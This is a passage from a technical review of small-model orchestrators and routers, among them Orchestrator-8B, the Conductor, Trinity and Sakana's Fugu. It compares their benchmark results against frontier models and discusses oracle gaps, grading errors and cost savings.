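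GPT-5 did much worse as an orchestrator than with basic tools alone. As an orchestrator, it called the weaker GPT-5-mini about twice as often as it called another copy of itself. A frontier model that hasn't been trained to delegate is therefore a weak baseline for Orchestrator-8B, and GPT-5 with basic tools is a better one.

### Where the ability comes from

Qwen3-8B gained 26 points on HLE once it could call the larger models, before any training, and training added another 6.5. The untrained model relied on GPT-5, calling it an average of six times per task across the three benchmarks.

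Training mainly made the orchestrator selective about which models it called. Orchestrator-8B averaged 1.6 calls to GPT-5, 1.7 to GPT-5-mini and 1.3 to Qwen3-32B per task. It still used GPT-5 in about 40% of its steps on Tau-squared-Bench. Small specialists handled very little of the work, as the orchestrator called the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model only about once in ten tasks.

Su and colleagues also tested the orchestrator with a different pool of models, which did not include GPT-5 and had Claude Opus 4.1 as one of its strongest models.

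| System | HLE | FRAMES | Tau-squared-Bench | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, basic tools | 19.8% | 63.5% | 46.0% | 76.2¢ |
| Qwen3-8B, new pool | 12.6% | 34.9% | 38.3% | 37.9¢ |
| Orchestrator-8B, new pool | 22.0% | 73.8% | 48.8% | 34.8¢ |

Orchestrator-8B lost 15 points on HLE and 31 on Tau-squared-Bench when the team replaced GPT-5 and the other models it called. Losing GPT-5 may not account for the whole drop, because the other models changed too and the orchestrator had never trained with the Claude models. But it scored only two or three points above Claude Opus 4.1 on both benchmarks, which suggests that its scores on them depend heavily on the best model it calls.

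On FRAMES, by contrast, Orchestrator-8B lost only 2.5 points. It beat Claude Opus 4.1 by ten points and scored more than twice as high as the untrained Qwen3-8B with the same pool. A well-trained orchestrator may be able to organise a search for several facts with workers of varying quality, whereas HLE requires at least one model that can answer a very hard question.

### The Conductor: plans in plain language

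Orchestrator-8B chooses each step after receiving the result of the previous one. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin et al., 2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained to write the whole plan in advance. Most of the researchers worked at the Japanese company Sakana AI.

The Conductor's plan has up to five steps, written as three lists that give each step's instruction in ordinary language, the number of the worker that receives it, and the earlier answers that worker may read. For a programming problem about counting parts of a list, the Conductor instructed one worker to develop an efficient algorithm and another, which could read the first one's answer, to implement it in Python. The last worker's output is the system's answer.

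Training the Conductor needed only 960 problems and two graphics processors, plus the calls to the workers. The reward was 0 if software couldn't read the Conductor's plan, 0.5 if the plan was readable but the answer was wrong, and 1 if the answer was right. The worker pool contained GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and three open models with 27 to 32 billion parameters, one of which was included both with and without reasoning.

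Nielsen and colleagues tested the system with generous limits on the workers' reasoning, and again with answers of at most 4,096 tokens and as little reasoning as each model allowed. The table compares the system with whichever worker did best on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Best worker, full reasoning | Conductor, full reasoning | Best worker, restricted | Conductor, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
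| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 99.0% | 99.4% | 85.3% | 89.3% |
| MMLU (multiple choice in 57 subjects) | 93.5% | 94.1% | 91.5% | 93.1% |
| RLPR (general reasoning) | 42.2% | 44.8% | 39.6% | 42.6% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 82.9% | 83.9% | 57.5% | 64.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 90.8% | 93.3% | 46.7% | 66.7% |
| BigCodeBench (programs that use many functions) | 37.5% | 37.9% | 35.8% | 37.8% |
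| GPQA | 84.8% | 87.5% | 75.3% | 81.3% |

The Conductor led in every comparison, but by at most three points when the workers could reason fully, and its lead on AIME amounted to less than one of the 30 problems. The leads were larger when the workers could barely reason, because several calls gave the system thinking time that a single call lacked. This is consistent with Tran and Kiela's finding that groups of agents lose their advantage once a single agent has enough tokens. Extra computation doesn't explain the whole lead, since the Conductor averaged 72.4% on the first four benchmarks, while Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 67.6% with five times the token limit.

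### Choosing a model and writing its instructions

An orchestrator can help by picking the right model for a question or by dividing the question well. Nielsen and colleagues separated these two effects by making the Conductor send every step to GPT-5.

| System, full reasoning | AIME 2025 | BigCodeBench | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 90.8% | 32.8% | 82.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 78.3% | 37.5% | 84.8% |
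| Conductor with GPT-5 only | 93.3% | 33.5% | 82.6% |
| Conductor with all workers | 93.3% | 37.9% | 87.5% |

Dividing the work among copies of GPT-5 raised its average by about one point, and access to the other models added three more. On BigCodeBench, switching to Gemini alone would have achieved nearly all of that gain. On GPQA, the full system also beat Gemini by 2.7 points, or about five questions, so combining models had some value beyond finding the best one.

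The instructions mattered most for programming. Under the restricted limits, the team also trained a version that chose the workers but told each of them only to "Solve the user question". This change lowered the score on LiveCodeBench from 64.3% to 58.6%, but lowered scores on the other three training benchmarks by less than one point. Specific instructions may help workers meet the many detailed requirements of programming problems.

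Nielsen and colleagues also replaced the Conductor with frontier models that had not been trained for the role. With the three commercial models as workers, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the Conductor on AIME and GPQA, came within three points on BigCodeBench, and fell 14 points behind on LiveCodeBench. GPT-5 did even worse on LiveCodeBench, scoring 67.4% as a planner, compared with 82.9% when it answered the questions itself. Both planners gave too much work to models that were poor at the task, whereas the small Conductor had learned from its training results which models to use.

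### The Conductor with open models only

Nielsen and colleagues briefly trained the Conductor further with random subsets of its model pool, so that it could adapt to whichever models a user had. With only the open models as workers, it beat Claude Sonnet 4 by almost 10% under the restricted limits. The best open model had scored below Claude on average, so the Conductor got better results by combining the open models than any of them achieved alone.

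This is the closest any of these experiments comes to a system that works without the frontier developers' permission. But its workers had 27 to 32 billion parameters, around three or four times the usual maximum for a small model, and Claude Sonnet 4 ran with its reasoning switched off. With full reasoning and a longer limit, Claude's LiveCodeBench score rose from 38.0% to 46.5%, and GPT-5 reached 82.9%. The experiment shows that a small orchestrator can improve the results of medium-sized open models, but not that such a system could replace a frontier model running without those restrictions.

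The Conductor paper notes in its ethics statement that reliance on expensive models might worsen the economic divide.

### Trinity: a much smaller coordinator

Choosing a worker may need far fewer than 7 billion parameters. *Trinity* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), another project led by Sakana AI, uses a 0.6-billion-parameter model as the coordinator. It discards the text the model writes and keeps only its internal state, a list of 1,024 numbers that the model computes while processing the conversation. A small added component, the selection head, turns those numbers into ten scores, one for each of the seven workers and three roles.

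The next worker and its role are usually those with the highest scores. A "thinker" proposes a plan or criticises the work so far, a "worker" carries out a step, and a "verifier" accepts the answer or asks for a revision. Each role has its own standard prompt, so the coordinator doesn't write any instructions. The process ends when a verifier accepts the answer or after five turns.

Xu and colleagues trained the selection head, which has about 10,000 parameters, with an evolutionary method called sep-CMA-ES. The method starts with one set of parameters, creates about 32 randomly altered copies and tests each copy 16 times. It then averages the best copies, giving the most successful ones more weight, and repeats from that average. It also learns how much to vary each parameter. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached 25.3% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 61.5% for the evolutionary method,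 because each long and expensive attempt gave only a pass or a fail.

With answer length limited, Trinity only slightly outperformed its best worker on unfamiliar benchmarks. It solved one more of the 30 AIME problems and about three more of the 198 GPQA questions, and tied with Claude Sonnet 4 on BigCodeBench. On LiveCodeBench with no limit on answer length, Trinity scored 86.2% and GPT-5 alone scored 83.8%, a difference of about four problems out of 175. That lead depended on repeated calls, as Trinity scored 82.3% when limited to two turns.

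The coordinator probably succeeds by identifying the type of question. Xu and colleagues found that a simple classifier could use the coordinator's internal state to identify without error which of four training benchmarks a question came from. A model can identify a programming problem and send it to GPT-5 without being able to write the program itself. Real requests may be harder to sort than questions from four distinct benchmarks.

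The Conductor used the same pool as Trinity under the same restrictions, so comparing the two roughly shows what written instructions add. The Conductor scored one to three points higher on the four training benchmarks and solved five more AIME problems. A very small model therefore seems able to provide much of the benefit of orchestration, but writing a good plan takes more ability than choosing a worker.

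### Fugu against its own workers

Sakana AI turned both projects into commercial products. Its *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (June 2026) describes two versions, Fugu and Fugu-Ultra. Fugu develops Trinity's approach. It picks one model for each input, without assigning roles, and can pick again at every turn of a long task. Fugu-Ultra develops the Conductor's approach and writes plans of up to five steps. The report doesn't give the size of either orchestrator, so it's uncertain whether they count as small.

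Sakana AI first trained Fugu on questions that every worker model had attempted several times. The training target was a set of probabilities that favoured the more successful workers but still gave some weight to a close second. Sakana then used evolutionary training on complete programming tasks. Some models that were good at proposing a solution were less reliable at editing files or responding to errors, which single questions hadn't revealed.

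When every worker in Fugu-Ultra could see the first one's tool use, the later ones tended to continue with the same approach and added little. Fugu-Ultra therefore prevents workers within a plan from seeing each other's work, except where the plan lets one read another's answer. All workers can read the record of earlier plans, so they don't have to find the same files again.

The table compares both versions with the three named members of the pool.

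| Benchmark | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Fugu | Fugu-Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 69.2 | 58.6 | 54.2 | 59.0 | 73.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 74.6 | 78.2 | 70.3 | 80.2 | 82.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 87.8 | 85.3 | 88.5 | 92.9 | 93.2 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | 84.8 | 88.4 | 82.9 | 87.8 | 90.8 |
| HLE, no tools | 49.8 | 41.4 | 44.4 | 47.2 | 50.0 |
| CharXiv (questions about charts) | 84.2 | 84.1 | 83.3 | 85.1 | 86.6 |
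| GPQA | 92.0 | 93.6 | 94.3 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 53.5 | 56.1 | 58.9 | 60.1 | 58.7 |
| Tau-cubed banking (customer service) | 20.6 | 20.6 | 8.4 | 21.7 | 20.6 |
| Long Context Reasoning | 67.7 | 74.3 | 72.7 | 74.7 | 73.3 |
| MRCR v2 (finding details in long texts) | 87.9 | 94.8 | 84.9 | 86.6 | 93.6 |

Fugu-Ultra's clearest gains were in programming, where it beat the best worker by about four or five points on three benchmarks. It barely led on HLE, tied in customer service, and scored slightly below a worker on SciCode and both long-text benchmarks. The cheaper Fugu beat every worker on seven benchmarks but scored ten points below one of its own workers, Claude Opus 4.8, on SWE-Bench Pro.

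GPT-5.5 had the highest simple average of the three workers over the eleven benchmarks, at 70.5, while Fugu-Ultra averaged 74.4. Someone who knew the best worker for each benchmark in advance, and used only that one, would have averaged 72.8. Knowing which model is good at which type of task would therefore have been enough to get more than half of Fugu-Ultra's advantage over GPT-5.5.

Some of the remaining gain may come from differences in testing. Most of the workers' scores came from their developers or from public leaderboards, while Sakana AI ran Fugu itself. On LiveCodeBench, Sakana AI fixed a fault in the grading software that had rejected some valid programs, and compared Fugu's score with scores from another organisation's version of the test. On LiveCodeBench Pro, where Sakana AI also ran the other models, Fugu-Ultra led by 2.4 points.

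Some individual runs contain useful coordination. In one Terminal-Bench task, GPT-5.5 set up a server for software packages and got a reply that seemed to confirm it could be reached. Fugu-Ultra then prompted Claude Opus 4.8 to look for risks. Claude found that the reply had come from a leftover process and that the setup had several faults. GPT-5.5 used these findings to finish the job. Choosing a single worker at the start would not have produced this exchange, although a second copy of GPT-5.5 might have found the same problem.

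The results on longer, more open tasks are mixed. Sakana AI had Fugu-Ultra and three single models each run 123 experiments to improve the training of a small language model. Fugu-Ultra had the best average result, but its lead over the second-best model was smaller than the variation between repeated runs. It had a much clearer lead in writing a program to recover the reading order of old Japanese letters, whose characters are scattered across the page. It scored 0.776 on 25 pages, compared with 0.642 for the best single model. Sakana AI chose these tasks itself, so the results are weak evidence of how often orchestration helps in ordinary work.

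### Fugu and newer models

A new single model can quickly overtake an orchestrated system. Claude Fable 5 scored 80% on SWE-Bench Pro in the same month that Sakana AI reported 73.7% for Fugu-Ultra. Sakana AI had left Fable 5 out of Fugu's pool of workers because it wasn't publicly available. Sakana AI compares Fugu's improvement over its workers to the improvement from a new generation of models, but Fable 5 improved more on this benchmark. On GPQA, Sakana AI reports that both versions of Fugu scored higher than Fable 5.

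Orchestrators can also improve when their workers do. In September, Sakana AI's *Introducing Fugu Max and Fugu Ultra v2* (2026) announced a new version of Fugu-Ultra whose worker pool excluded Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. On Chartography, a chart-interpretation test, it scored 48.3, compared with 29.5 for Fable 5 and 27.3 for Claude Opus 5. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test, it scored 74.3. It had the best or joint-best score on five of eight benchmarks.

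These results are better evidence for orchestration than the June ones in one respect, because the system beat at least one strong model it could not call. But one of the five benchmarks is Sakana AI's own, and none of the five appeared in the June report, so the results can't be used to measure improvement since June. Sakana AI says that Fugu Ultra v2 doesn't rely on individual proprietary frontier models, but leaving out three of them supports only the narrower claim that the system doesn't need those three. The other new product, Fugu Max, uses more open and specialised models, including NVIDIA's Nemotron family, and competes mainly with models in a similar price range.

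### Other orchestrators and their workers

In *Uno-Orchestra*, Cui, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model that can answer an easy question itself or divide a harder one into parts. For each part, it chooses a worker and a type of action, such as retrieving a document or running code. The workers were nine commercial models, ranging from the cheap Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

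During reinforcement learning, the team identified the workers to the orchestrator only by numbered labels, which it reassigned for every task. The orchestrator therefore had to choose workers based on their output rather than on information about Claude or GPT from its earlier training. The system averaged 77.0% over 13 benchmarks, about 16% above the best competing system with a multi-step workflow, at roughly a tenth of the cost. The team also built a pool without commercial models, but it included Qwen2.5 models of every size, so it too contained large models.

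*AOrchestra* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines a worker by its instruction, the context it receives, its tools and the model it runs on. The orchestrator creates each worker when it needs one, and its only job is to delegate and decide when to finish. The main experiments used Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, none of which is known to fit on a consumer device, so they test whether this way of dividing work helps a capable model, not a small one.

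With Gemini 3 Flash, the system completed 80.0% of GAIA tasks, compared with 49.1% for a single agent in a simple loop and 66.1% for the best competing software. On SWE-Bench Verified, it completed 82%, compared with 64% for the simple agent. The simple agent solved 82% of the SWE-Bench tasks at least once in three tries, so extra attempts could explain that gain. On GAIA, three tries brought it only to 66.1%, so extra attempts can't explain the gain there. Giving each worker only the relevant context probably helped on GAIA.

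The advantage was less consistent with other models. With DeepSeek-V3.2, a lightweight programming agent called Mini-SWE completed 84% of the SWE-Bench tasks, while AOrchestra completed 76%. Kim and colleagues also found that the same division of work could improve results on one benchmark and worsen them on another.

### What remains untested for all-small pipelines

The ToolOrchestra experiments and those of Żywot and colleagues both used Qwen3-8B, which allows a comparison of the same small model with different helpers. The two groups used different software and different selections of HLE questions, so only large differences between their results are meaningful.

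| What Qwen3-8B had to work with | HLE |
|---|---|
| Web search and other basic tools | 4.7% |
| Three workers of its own size, in Żywot and colleagues' system | 4.0% |
| A pool with GPT-5, before training | 30.6% |
| A pool with GPT-5, after training | 37.1% |

The model gained no visible advantage on these questions from workers of its own size, while access to GPT-5 multiplied its score by more than six. An orchestrator can route a question to the right specialist, get a second answer or have the work checked, but choosing among workers doesn't help if none of them has the knowledge to answer the question. HLE is an extreme case because it depends heavily on specialist knowledge. An all-small pipeline might do better on FRAMES, where a system can look up the facts.

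None of these experiments involved training a small orchestrator to call only small workers, each with its own specialist training. That would directly test whether small specialists can replace a general agent. The results offer some encouragement for trying it. Training the Conductor with varied pools made it better at using weak workers, and Orchestrator-8B gained most from training on FRAMES with its weaker pool. A useful experiment would give the trained pipeline and a current frontier model the same tools and the same complete tasks, and measure how often at least one of the small workers could solve each part.

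Orchestrators can spread more easily than the large models they call. A university group could afford the two graphics processors that trained the Conductor, and Trinity's selection head is small enough to email. Anyone using either system would still have to buy access to GPT-5, Claude or Gemini to get the scores in these tables.

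## Measurements of how well routers choose a model

A router has to pick a model from the request alone, whereas a trained orchestrator can use intermediate results to choose the next worker. Researchers have tested routers' choices on hundreds of thousands of questions, and their results apply to any pipeline that hands a step to one specialist and accepts the answer without checking it.

### How a router learns and how researchers score it

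To train a router, researchers put the same questions to every model in the pool and record which models answer each one correctly. The router learns from this record to predict which models will answer a new question correctly. The researchers then test it on questions they held back from training. The router picks a model for each question, and its score is the share of questions that the chosen models answer correctly.

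Evaluations of routers compare a router's score with two others. The first is the score of the best single model, the one with the highest average. A router that can't beat it is only worth using if it saves money. The second is the upper bound, the score of an oracle router that always picks a model with the right answer if the pool contains one.

A nearest-neighbour router is one of the simplest designs.

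1. An embedding model turns each training question into a list of numbers, so that questions with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. When a new request arrives, the embedding model turns it into a list too.
3. The router finds the training questions with the most similar lists, for example the nearest ten.
4. For each model in the pool, it counts how many of those ten the model answered correctly.
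5. It sends the request to the model with the highest count.

Suppose a user asks for the cheapest of twelve quotes after a 3% discount, and the ten nearest training questions are mostly about percentages. If a mathematics model solved nine of them and a general model solved seven, the router sends the request to the mathematics model without attempting the calculation.

A router can also take cost into account by choosing the model with the highest value of (1 − λ)p − λc, where p is the estimated chance of a correct answer, c is the model's cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ is the weight given to cost. With λ = 0.2, an expensive model with p = 0.9 and c = 1 scores 0.52, while a cheap one with p = 0.7 and c = 0.1 scores 0.54, so the router chooses the cheap one.

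### Ten methods on the same data

Developers usually test their routers on their own choice of models and questions, so their results are hard to compare. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, January 2026) tested ten routing methods on a shared set of 391,645 recorded answers from 33 models to questions in 21 datasets. Twenty of the models have 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the other thirteen, including GPT-5, are larger.

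Qwen3-8B was the best single small model, averaging 69% over 15 datasets. Using the best small model for each dataset would give an average of 73%. The leading routers came close to 73%, while the oracle scored about 20 points higher than they did. Li and colleagues suggest that much of the routers' gain comes from telling broad subjects apart, such as mathematics and programming. Replacing the embedding model with a much weaker one made little difference, which fits this explanation.

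The routers did badly on questions that few models answered correctly. On the 12% of test questions that at most three of the twenty small models got right, two of the leading routers scored 23% and 25%.

GPT-5 was the best single model in the pool of larger models. The best router was about 4% more accurate than GPT-5, or could match its accuracy at 31.7% lower cost. Several others, including published methods that choose between one strong and one cheap model, did not reliably beat GPT-5 or save money without losing accuracy. OpenRouter's commercial router scored 24.7% below GPT-5, even though it could choose GPT-5.

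A router that did about as well as the best small model for each dataset would still have been far behind the frontier of summer 2025. On GPQA, the best of the twenty small models scored 60.6%, while GPT-5 scored 84.8%. The scores were 67.7% and 86.5% on LiveCodeBench, and 76.7% and 88.3% on AIME. The oracle's score suggests that better routers could narrow the gap, but only if a router can achieve that score.

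### The routing plateau

*The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. Some used neural networks to predict each model's chance of success, some ranked models from their wins and losses as in chess, and one used nearest neighbours. The top five methods differed by only 0.22 percentage points on average, while the best configurations scored 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle.

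The table compares nearest neighbours with the best method on each benchmark. It also gives the share of hard questions, meaning those that at most about 30% of the models (or three models, in smaller pools) answered correctly.

| Benchmark | Nearest neighbours | Best method | Hard questions | Hard questions' share of the gap to the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RouterBench | 80.39% | 80.39% | 13.2% | 64.1% |
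| Nine-by-30k | 68.36% | 68.38% | 14.0% | 64.8% |
| EmbedLLM | 67.16% | 67.51% | 43.2% | 80.7% |
| R2-Bench | 82.08% | 82.12% | 16.0% | 68.0% |
| CARROT/SPROUT | 86.78% | 86.85% | 8.5% | 53.3% |

Years of more elaborate designs had therefore barely improved on nearest neighbours. Lu and colleagues argue that routers learn which models are strong overall and which are strong at each kind of task, but can't predict which model will solve a particular hard question. In their data, routers chose the strongest models about as often on hard questions as on all questions, although the correct answers to hard questions were spread more evenly across the pool of models.

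Two leading routers could pick different models on up to 70% of questions and still have nearly equal scores, because each solved about the same number of questions that the other missed. One would expect this if their choices between similarly rated models were close to arbitrary.

More training helped only slightly. Lu and colleagues increased the training set from 23,000 questions to 302,000, used a larger embedding model and trained it specifically for routing. These changes together raised the average accuracy of eight routers by 1.24 points, which left them 13.3 points below the oracle. Nearest neighbours reached the same average with the larger training set and embedding model but without the training for routing.

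These results show that current methods are close to a limit, but they don't show that every possible router would face the same limit. In *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026) point out that the text of a question might contain useful information that the tested routers didn't extract. They distinguish the oracle's gain from the gain of the best possible router that sees only the question. That router can't gain more than the oracle, and may gain much less.

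### Luck in the oracle's score

Suppose two models each have a 50% chance of solving each question in a set, and their errors are independent. If each answers once, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 75%, so the oracle scores 75% on average. A router has to choose before either model answers, so it averages 50% whichever model it picks. The oracle's extra 25 points come from choosing after seeing which answers are right.

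Two specialists could have the same average score. Suppose one model always solves law questions and never chemistry questions, the other does the reverse, and the test contains equal numbers of both. Each model scores 50%, the oracle scores 100%, and a router that can tell law from chemistry also scores 100%. Repeated answers to the same question can show whether the model that got it right was a specialist or just lucky, which a single answer from each model can't.

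Chen (2026), in *How Much of the Routing Gap Is Real?*, used repeated answers to separate these effects. For each question, the ceiling for a router is p*, the success rate of the model most likely to solve it. If errors are independent, the oracle exceeds this ceiling by

(1 − p*) × (1 − the probability that all the other models fail).

The oracle score exceeds the best score a router can reach by the chance that the best model for the question fails while another one succeeds. In the example with two models, this excess is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. It grows with the size of the pool. Ten models that each solve a question 10% of the time give an oracle score of 65%, although a router can reach only 10%.

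Chen analysed 30 answers per question from each of 11 small open models. On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, the best single model scored 96.3% and the oracle scored 99.4%. A router that always chose the best model for each question would have scored 99.0%. Luck made up the remaining 12% of the gap between the best single model and the oracle. Its share was 36% on MATH-500, a set of harder problems, and 43% on the hardest of those. Most of the gap therefore came from lasting differences between models, but luck mattered most on hard questions, where routers seem to fail most. Li and colleagues found that routers often missed the only correct model, but some of those models had probably answered correctly by luck.

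Lu and colleagues found a smaller effect. They had each model answer each question ten times and counted it as right if most of its answers were correct. The oracle's score fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%, leaving about 93% of the gap. However, this rule treats a model that is right six times in ten as always right, and one that is right four times in ten as always wrong. It reduces the noise in the record but doesn't measure the ceiling that Chen calculated, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

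Repeated runs can't remove every kind of luck. Shihab and colleagues tested eight models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. On MMLU, the best one scored 60.7% and the oracle 91.3%. Each model chose the option with the highest probability, so another run would normally give the same answer. But MMLU questions have four options, and eight models that guessed independently would give an oracle score of 1 − 0.75⁸, or 90%. These models did know many of the answers, but a model with a wrong belief can still pick the right letter by accident, and no router could predict that from the question.

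On the four main tests in that study, the best router recovered only 7.5 to 14.4% of the oracle's gain. On MMLU, it gained about two points out of a possible 31. A stricter analysis of three of the routers did not rule out zero gain over the best single model.

*The Capability Frontier* (Fowler, Smith and colleagues, 2026) gives the largest estimate of the gain from ideal routing after correcting for luck. The team, most of whom work at the routing company Martian, had 21 models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer 16 benchmarks ten times. They then used statistical models to estimate each model's true chance of success on each question. A router that knew those chances would average 88.8%, compared with 82.4% for the best model on each benchmark.

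Fowler and colleagues describe this as a 54% reduction in errors. That figure averages the percentage reductions on each benchmark, so it gives great weight to benchmarks that were already almost solved. The reduction calculated from the two average scores is 36%. The gain of 6.4 points is still substantial. It can't come from matching models to benchmarks, because the baseline already does that. It would require knowing each model's chance of answering each question correctly, which existing routers fail to predict.

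The gain can also disappear when the pool contains a model that is already good at the task. *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (Chen, 2026) tested two NVIDIA reasoning models and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH-500 in November. NVIDIA's 9-billion-parameter model scored 96.1%, the same as its 49-billion-parameter model and 20 points above the Llama model. Choosing models by their true chances of solving each problem would have scored an estimated 1.3 points more than using the 9-billion-parameter model alone. For this kind of task, one good small model would do nearly as well as routing across the pool.

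### How much task type explains

*Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (Lee, 2026) examined what makes up the remaining gap. Fourteen models, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, answered 294 questions in Korean, English and Hindi. The questions covered seven types of task, such as arithmetic, programming and extracting data from documents. Each model answered every question twice, and Lee gave credit only if both answers were right.

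| Way of choosing a model | Correct answers out of 294 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 for everything | 245 |
| Best model for each task type | 266 |
| Best model for each task type and language | 268 |
| Oracle | 274 |

Routing could gain 29 questions, and a fixed list with one model per task type gained 21 of them. Choosing models by language as well gained two more. That left six questions, five of them programming problems, for a router that judges each question individually.

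The list had an unfair advantage, because Lee chose the models and scored them on the same questions. Each type of task also came from a single source, so the list may partly reflect which models suited that source's questions. A gain of the remaining six questions, about 2% of the total, would be hard to detect, because running the same test twice with settings meant to give identical results changed 5.4% of the individual scores.

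By this estimate, a router could gain less than the 6.4 points that Fowler and colleagues found within benchmarks. The gap seems to depend a good deal on the models and questions. But a fixed list takes almost no work to build, so it is a sensible baseline for any learned router, as is the best single model.

Most of these studies used general models or models that differed only because different companies had trained them. The specialists in a pipeline would differ more, by design. *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (2026) reports that light additional training produced a large apparent oracle gap, but that chance could account for much of it, and no routing rule clearly improved on a single model. Stronger training on different datasets produced specialists with detectable strengths, and routers gained from them only at the levels of reliability where the specialists differed. Developers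 may therefore gain more from making the specialists more distinct than from improving the router.

### Errors in the grading

Grading errors can also make the gap wrong. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (Garg and Sagtani, May 2026) tested four sizes of Google's Gemma 4, from about 2 to 31 billion parameters, on nearly 52,000 questions. A language model graded the answers. For two multiple-choice tests, the paper also checked the chosen letter against the answer key.

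| Test and grading method | Smallest model | Largest model | Gain from the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, model as judge | 42.4% | 58.3% | 15.9 points |
| MMLU, answer key | 53.2% | 82.1% | 28.9 points |
| MedQA (medical exam questions), model as judge | 38.1% | 88.8% | 50.7 points |
| MedQA, answer key | 42.9% | 83.3% | 40.4 points |

On MMLU, the judge gave low scores to many answers that had the right letter, which understated the benefit of sending questions to the larger model by nearly half. On MedQA, it gave the larger models credit for fluent medical explanations that ended in the wrong letter. Length limits added to the errors by cutting off 65% of the MMLU answers and 57% of the MedQA answers. Some answers also never stated a letter in a form the software could read.

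Garg and Sagtani conclude that existing estimates of the potential gain from routing are substantially inflated. Their MedQA result supports this, but on MMLU the correction increases the estimated gain. It is safer to conclude that an oracle score based on a model's grading could be wrong in either direction.

Faulty grades also affect how routers learn. In Garg and Sagtani's training data, the smallest model appeared good enough for 79% of the questions, and standard routers learned to choose it every time. They did the same when the researchers replaced the information about each question with random numbers, so the routers had learned nothing about the questions.

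### Checking answers afterwards

A system that can recognise a correct answer doesn't have to predict which model will produce one. It can call both of the two models that each succeed half the time and keep a correct answer if either gives one, which raises the success rate from 50% to 75%. Calling one of the models twice gives the same success rate.

Chen proves a general version of this. If the best model for a question answers correctly with probability p*, then at least one of K independent attempts by that model is correct with probability 1 − (1 − p*)ᴷ. One attempt by each model in a pool of K can't do better if their errors are independent, because every other model fails at least as often. For the part of the gap that comes from luck, retrying a good model is therefore as useful as having a varied pool. In the November test, at least one of three attempts by NVIDIA's 9-billion-parameter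 model was correct 98.0% of the time, the same as with one attempt by each of the three models.

When a system can check its answers, the main advantage of a varied pool is that another specialist may correctly answer a question that one model gets wrong on every try. The system can try specialists in turn without predicting which will succeed. Fowler and colleagues estimate that choosing among several answers from all 21 models would cut errors by 82%, compared with 54% for always choosing the best model beforehand. They call these gains achievable today, but the 82% figure assumes a judge that is free and never makes a mistake.

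Some steps in a pipeline come close to this ideal. A program can run tests on code, confirm that an invoice total adds up or compare a database with its required final state. In these cases, small models are cheap enough to try several times. For other tasks, Lu and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the models begin their answers and the router chooses based on those beginnings.

Without a reliable check, a system must use either voting, which can't correct mistakes the models share, or another model as judge. On MedQA, the judge approved 88.8% of the largest model's answers, but only 83.3% matched the answer key. A cascade using this judge would have accepted some wrong medical answers because they were well written, instead of passing those questions to another model.

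## Cost studies and reports from systems in use

Moving work to a small model saves less if a larger model has to redo some of it. Suppose an agent takes ten steps, each costing 20 units with a large model and 1 unit with a small one. If the developer moves six steps to the small model, the total cost falls from 200 units to 86, a saving of 57%. If the large model then has to redo a fifth of those six steps, the total averages 110 units and the saving falls to 45%.

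In general, the saving is m × (1 − c − r − v), where m is the share of steps moved to the small model, c is the small model's cost per step, r is the share of moved steps that the large model redoes, and v is the cost of checking a moved step. Both c and v are fractions of the large model's cost per step. The example assumes free checks. If each check costs 30% of a large-model step, the saving drops to 27%, and at 75% it disappears. The 40 to 70% figures that Belcak and colleagues gave for three agents are estimates of m, not of the saving.

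Developers have trouble measuring r. DAPLab's *why your agent needs a model combo optimizer* (2026) points out that an agent with several steps often gets a score only for its final output. A wrong answer may come from a planner that gave bad instructions or from a worker that couldn't follow good ones. Mistakes that nobody notices add no correction costs, so a pipeline that makes them can look cheap.

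The formula also leaves out fixed costs. If the large model's bill was $1,000 a month, a 45% saving would be $450, and renting a processor for $500 a month would more than cancel it. Upkeep and retraining would add further costs.

### A trained classifier at Airbnb

In *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost*, Gibson and Elmalaha calculate how much traffic a dedicated processor needs to pay for itself. Their employer, Airbnb, checks content for breaches of its pricing rules before publishing it. The check runs thousands of times a minute and has to finish within 200 milliseconds. For this check, Gibson and Elmalaha fine-tuned Gemma4-E2B, a Google model with about 2 billion effective parameters, on hundreds of thousands of examples.

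The measure of quality was F1, which combines the share of flagged items that break the rules with the share of rule-breaking items that the model flags. Fine-tuning raised the small model's F1 from 0.563 to 0.902, about the same as the F1 of the best commercial models. Its median response time was 35 milliseconds, compared with about 900 for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

At Airbnb's volume, the frontier models would cost roughly a hundred times as much as the one processor that runs the classifier. The frontier models would be cheaper below about 15 to 30 requests a minute, because the processor costs the same when idle. Thirty requests a minute is 43,200 a day, far more than an office would need to process its invoices.

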